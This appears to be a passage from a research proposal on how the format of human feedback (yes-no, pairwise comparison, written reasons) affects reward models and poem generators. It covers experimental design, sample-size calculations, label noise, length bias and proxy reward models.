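The same people judge poems from one pool in all three formats, spending equal time on each. Suppose a yes-no answer takes 22.5 seconds including reading, a comparison 45 and a written reason 90. In two hours per format, each person gives 320 yes-no answers, 160 comparisons and 80 written reasons. The yes-no answers and comparisons cover the same 320 poems, and the written reasons cover 80 of them. Writing about a poem could change how someone later judges it, so the order of the formats varies between people, with a week between sessions.

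The test trains a scorer and a generator on each kind of answer. Every generator starts from the same reference model and is trained with the same method to raise its scorer's score. If one format used KTO and another used DPO, a difference between the generators could come from the method rather than the answers. Another generator is trained on shuffled yes-no labels to show how much training on these poems changes the output even when the labels carry no information.

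New judges, who gave none of the training answers, then compare the generators' poems without knowing which generator wrote them, and also say yes or no to each poem. If the goal is to learn each person's own taste, every person needs a separate scorer and generator, and that person should judge the results too.

If the yes-no scorer predicts held-out comparisons as well as the other scorers but its generator loses to theirs, equal ability to judge has not produced equal ability to generate. If its generator matches theirs, the larger number of yes-no answers has compensated for their coarseness. A second analysis, using only the 80 poems covered in every format, would show how much each kind of answer is worth regardless of the time it takes.

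Earlier studies have done parts of this experiment. Frick and colleagues had people evaluate the trained generators in a blind test, but reward models supplied the training labels. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and choices for the same responses, but trained their reward models on a language model's answers. Wu and colleagues gave people about equal time to mark errors or compare answers, and people judged the final outputs. Xu and colleagues trained on the same comparisons with and without splitting them, but used an AI judge to evaluate the results. Ye and Benton compared scores with written assessments, but a language model wrote the assessments.

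### How many judgements it needs

If two generators are equally good, each should win half the comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, we need

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting a 60% win rate takes about 194 comparisons, and detecting a 52% win rate takes about 4,900. Gwern's 210 comparisons could reliably detect only a large difference.

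A difference of 5 percentage points in win rate is a realistic target. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the best generator finished 38 points above the untrained Llama model on Chatbot Arena's scale, which corresponds to a win rate of about 55% against that model.

The reference model and the three main generators form six pairs, so comparing every pair takes about 4,700 judgements. Testing six pairs also gives six chances of a false alarm. Keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% raises the total to about 7,250 judgements, and including the generator trained on shuffled labels would raise it further.

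These figures assume that the judgements are independent. If each judge makes 20 comparisons, and the correlation between a judge's answers is 0.05, 780 comparisons provide only as much information as about 400 independent ones. It is better to use many judges and many requests, with a few answers from each.

The judgements should cover several training runs of each generator, because more judges can't make up for having only one run per feedback format. Some of Zhang and Ranganath's reinforcement-learning settings ended with win rates below 40% and others near 70%, so one bad run could easily make a good kind of feedback look useless.

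### What could mislead the experiment

Label noise limits how accurate any scorer can appear. Researchers should measure it by having people judge some of the outputs twice. Suppose people give the same yes-no answer both times in 80% of cases, and each answer has the same independent chance of being a slip. That chance is then about 11%, so a scorer that predicted people's settled opinions perfectly would match only about 89% of their answers. A scorer with 85% accuracy would be close to the limit. Without the repeated judgements, researchers might mistake a noisier format for a less informative one.

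People may also prefer an output for its length or tone. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scores rose mostly because responses got longer. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, lengths stayed much more stable. Researchers can ask for poems of a fixed length, or adjust the results for length and tone afterwards. They should also report the unadjusted results, because some readers do want longer or more cheerful poems.

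Using models as judges is cheaper than using people, but it can change the results. Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both used a reward model called ArmoRM to stand in for people's true preferences. Frick and colleagues included ArmoRM among the nine reward models in their experiment, but had people judge the results. The generator trained with ArmoRM came fifth and finished only 11 points above the untrained model, a win rate of about 52%, so raising ArmoRM's score is evidently not the same as pleasing people. A mathematical argument supports the results on the spread of scores, but the exact correlations could be different with human judges.

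The reference model can also account for much of a generator's success. Suppose we train a generator to imitate the winners of comparisons between the reference model's own outputs. Zhang and Ranganath prove that its best possible imitation has a win rate against the reference model of

0.5 + 2 × variance

Here the variance measures how much the reference model's outputs differ in their average chance of beating another of its outputs. If half of its poems are good and half are bad, and a good one always beats a bad one, the good poems win 75% of the time and the bad ones 25%. The variance is 0.0625, so the win rate is 62.5%. If only one poem in a hundred is good, the win rate is 50.5%, even though the labels are just as accurate. Detecting that improvement would take about 78,000 comparisons.
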